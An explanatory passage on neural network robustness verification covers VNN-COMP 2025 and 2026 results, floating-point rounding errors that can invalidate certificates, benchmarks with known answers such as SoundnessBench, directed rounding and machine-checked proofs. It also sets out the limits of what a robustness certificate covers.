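The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each test consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 tests in July 2026. It also notes that the best tools in both years combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

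Alpha-beta-CROWN, a direct descendant of CROWN, won both tracks in 2026. It combines optimised slopes, beta-CROWN's multipliers, GenBaB's splitting of curved functions, and cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation. On the regular track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 tests, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182.

The competition also shows how many properties bounds can prove without splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the test. The table compares how many properties the two tools proved.

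| Benchmark | Network | SuperSimple | Alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | fully connected, 300 ReLUs | 54 | 139 |
| Malware classification | convolutional | 120 | 121 |
| CIFAR-100 images | residual | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet images | residual | 0 | 139 |
| Power-grid control | ReLU, sigmoid and trigonometric functions | 17 | 62 |
| Object detection | convolutional and residual | 8 | 66 |
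| All regular benchmarks | | 544 | 1,982 |

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excluded images that plain CROWN could verify, and the TinyImageNet benchmark used a similar filter. On the malware networks, splitting added almost nothing.

Some of Reluplex's queries on the collision-avoidance networks ran for many hours. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 186 tests on these networks within a limit of about two minutes each, many in about two seconds. Other benchmarks included vision transformers, image generators and networks with binary weights. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow changes to only a single pixel, so the result does not show that VGG-16 is robust to changes across the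 whole image.

Even networks trained to be certifiable can be hard to verify. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a recent certified-training method and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases unsettled. On one CIFAR-10 network, it certified 66.0% of the images at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and left another 6.6% unsettled. The competition used 60 of these cases, deliberately including hard ones, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled 38 of them.

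Vibecheck finished second in both tracks, scoring within 3% of the winner on the regular track, and received no penalties for wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### When rounding breaks the proof

The theorems behind these certificates assume real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, and round each result to fit. Suppose a lower bound on the margin is 3·w − 0.5 and an earlier step gave w = 1/6. The exact bound is zero, which does not prove that the margin is positive. A computer that keeps three significant digits stores w as 0.167 and gets 0.501 − 0.5 = 0.001. This is positive, so the program issues a certificate that the exact bound does not justify. Real computers make smaller rounding errors because they keep about seven digits in single precision or sixteen in double precision,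 but testing one epsilon on a large network can take a hundred billion multiplications, and the errors can add up.

Fast-Lin and CROWN use binary search to find the largest epsilon that passes. Rounding matters most there, because the bound may be only just positive. The programs released in 2018 used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so strictly speaking their radii are not proved. The effect on the published averages is probably negligible, because rounding errors are normally tiny compared with the distance between the certified radius and r0.

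Rounding errors can make a certificate false. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched an ordinary trained network and found inputs at which a complete verifier's claim of robustness was wrong. CROWN did not certify the images involved. A complete verifier certifies balls right up to the true boundary, where a small error can change the answer, while CROWN's looser bounds usually leave some room. But those bounds were not designed to guard against rounding errors, and Jia and Rinard also constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues showed that specially built networks can fool a complete verifier too. Relying on a certificate is therefore riskier for a network from an untrusted source than for one the user trained.

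Rounding also affects the network itself. With three significant digits, (1000 + 1) − 1000 gives 0, because 1001 rounds to 1000, but (1000 − 1000) + 1 gives 1. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different scores on two devices that add numbers in a different order or use a different precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that sound verifiers bound the full-precision network, and argues that this is the wrong target because users run the deployed network. A correct proof about the full-precision network may not hold for the deployed one.

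*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies tools that analyse a network's code, including its floating-point operations. These tools scale poorly to large networks, while verifiers that work with idealised networks can handle more than a million neurons. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies how floating-point arithmetic affects certificates that use Lipschitz constants.

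### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

A programming mistake can also make a verifier unsound. Such mistakes are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most hard verification problems. If a tool declares a ball safe and no attack finds an adversarial example in it, the tool may be right, or the attack may be too weak to find one that exists.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) solves this by using networks with known counterexamples. The networks are trained to misclassify certain chosen inputs while classifying most other inputs correctly and robustly, so that attacks would not easily find the counterexamples. The benchmark contains 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. A verifier that certifies one of these cases as safe must contain an error.

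Another benchmark in the competition turns 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks, using the same translation as the NP-hardness proof. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, so the correct answers are known. Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and two other tools solved all 100 correctly.

Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect answer by alpha-beta-CROWN on the regular track, in a set of 60 tests from the SoundnessBench developers. The NeuralSAT verifier received eight penalties on the same set. A penalty does not always mean a false proof, because verifiers are also penalized for invalid or missing counterexamples. The Agate verifier, for example, received 955 penalties, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

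Errors can go unnoticed when tests have no known answers. On the competition's vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's answers could all be correct, but the competition provides no evidence either way.

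Rounding complicates even checking counterexamples. The organisers run each one through a fixed version of a standard program and check the resulting scores against the property. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the property's conditions exactly. If the scores miss the required values by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that numerical details can still decide cases very close to the boundary.

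### Directed rounding and machine-checked proofs

Directed rounding protects a certificate from the verifier's own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, instead of to the nearest number. In the example with w = 1/6, the program would store 0.166 as the lower limit and get 0.498 − 0.5 = −0.002, so it would issue no certificate. The bounds become slightly looser but remain valid. Salman and colleagues note that DeepPoly, like DeepZ, takes rounding into account. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. To cover the deployed network as well, the bounds must also allow for rounding errors on the device that runs it.

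As another safeguard, the verifier can output a proof for a separate program to check. For branch and bound, the proof could list the splits and, for each case, the slopes and multipliers that give a positive bound. The checker would only have to recompute these bounds in exact fractions, without searching for them, so it could be short enough to inspect by hand. If the proof passed, a mistake in the larger verifier would not matter. The organisers of VNN-COMP describe requiring such proofs for every "safe" answer as a long-term goal.

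Researchers have also begun to verify the certifiers themselves. *TorchLean* (2026) implements CROWN-style bound propagation in Lean and proves its interval bounds sound. Its developers are still working on alpha-beta-CROWN's optimisation and branch and bound. The formally verified certifier from 2025, which uses the product of layer norms, is simpler, but its bounds are much looser on most networks.

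### What a valid certificate covers

A valid certificate covers one input, so each new image needs its own certificate. A certified accuracy of 66% on test images estimates how often the method will succeed on similar images, but doesn't guarantee success for any of them. A certificate also doesn't show that the network's decision is correct, since a network can misclassify an image robustly. The two vision transformers in the competition classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

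A certificate covers only one network with one set of weights. Retraining the network or storing its weights with fewer digits produces a different function, so the old radius no longer applies. If a camera or a program processes the image before it reaches the network, the certificate covers changes to the processed image, not to the original scene or image.

Finally, a certificate covers changes measured in one norm, and converting it to another norm can weaken it. An l-infinity radius also holds for the l-1 and l-2 norms, because the largest change to any pixel is never greater than the l-1 or l-2 norm of the whole change. But for an MNIST image, an l-2 radius guarantees only 1/28 of its value in the l-infinity norm. CROWN's average l-2 radius of 0.508 on the 3 x [1024] network therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of 0.018, compared with the 0.026 that CROWN certifies directly.

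Changes such as rotating an image or rewording a sentence do not fit naturally into any of these balls. Several VNN-COMP benchmarks approximate them with boxes. One uses the smallest box containing the numerical representations of a sentence's variants, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. Another involves an indoor camera that moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. Its box lets each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values recorded for that pixel during the movement. A proof for this box covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces.
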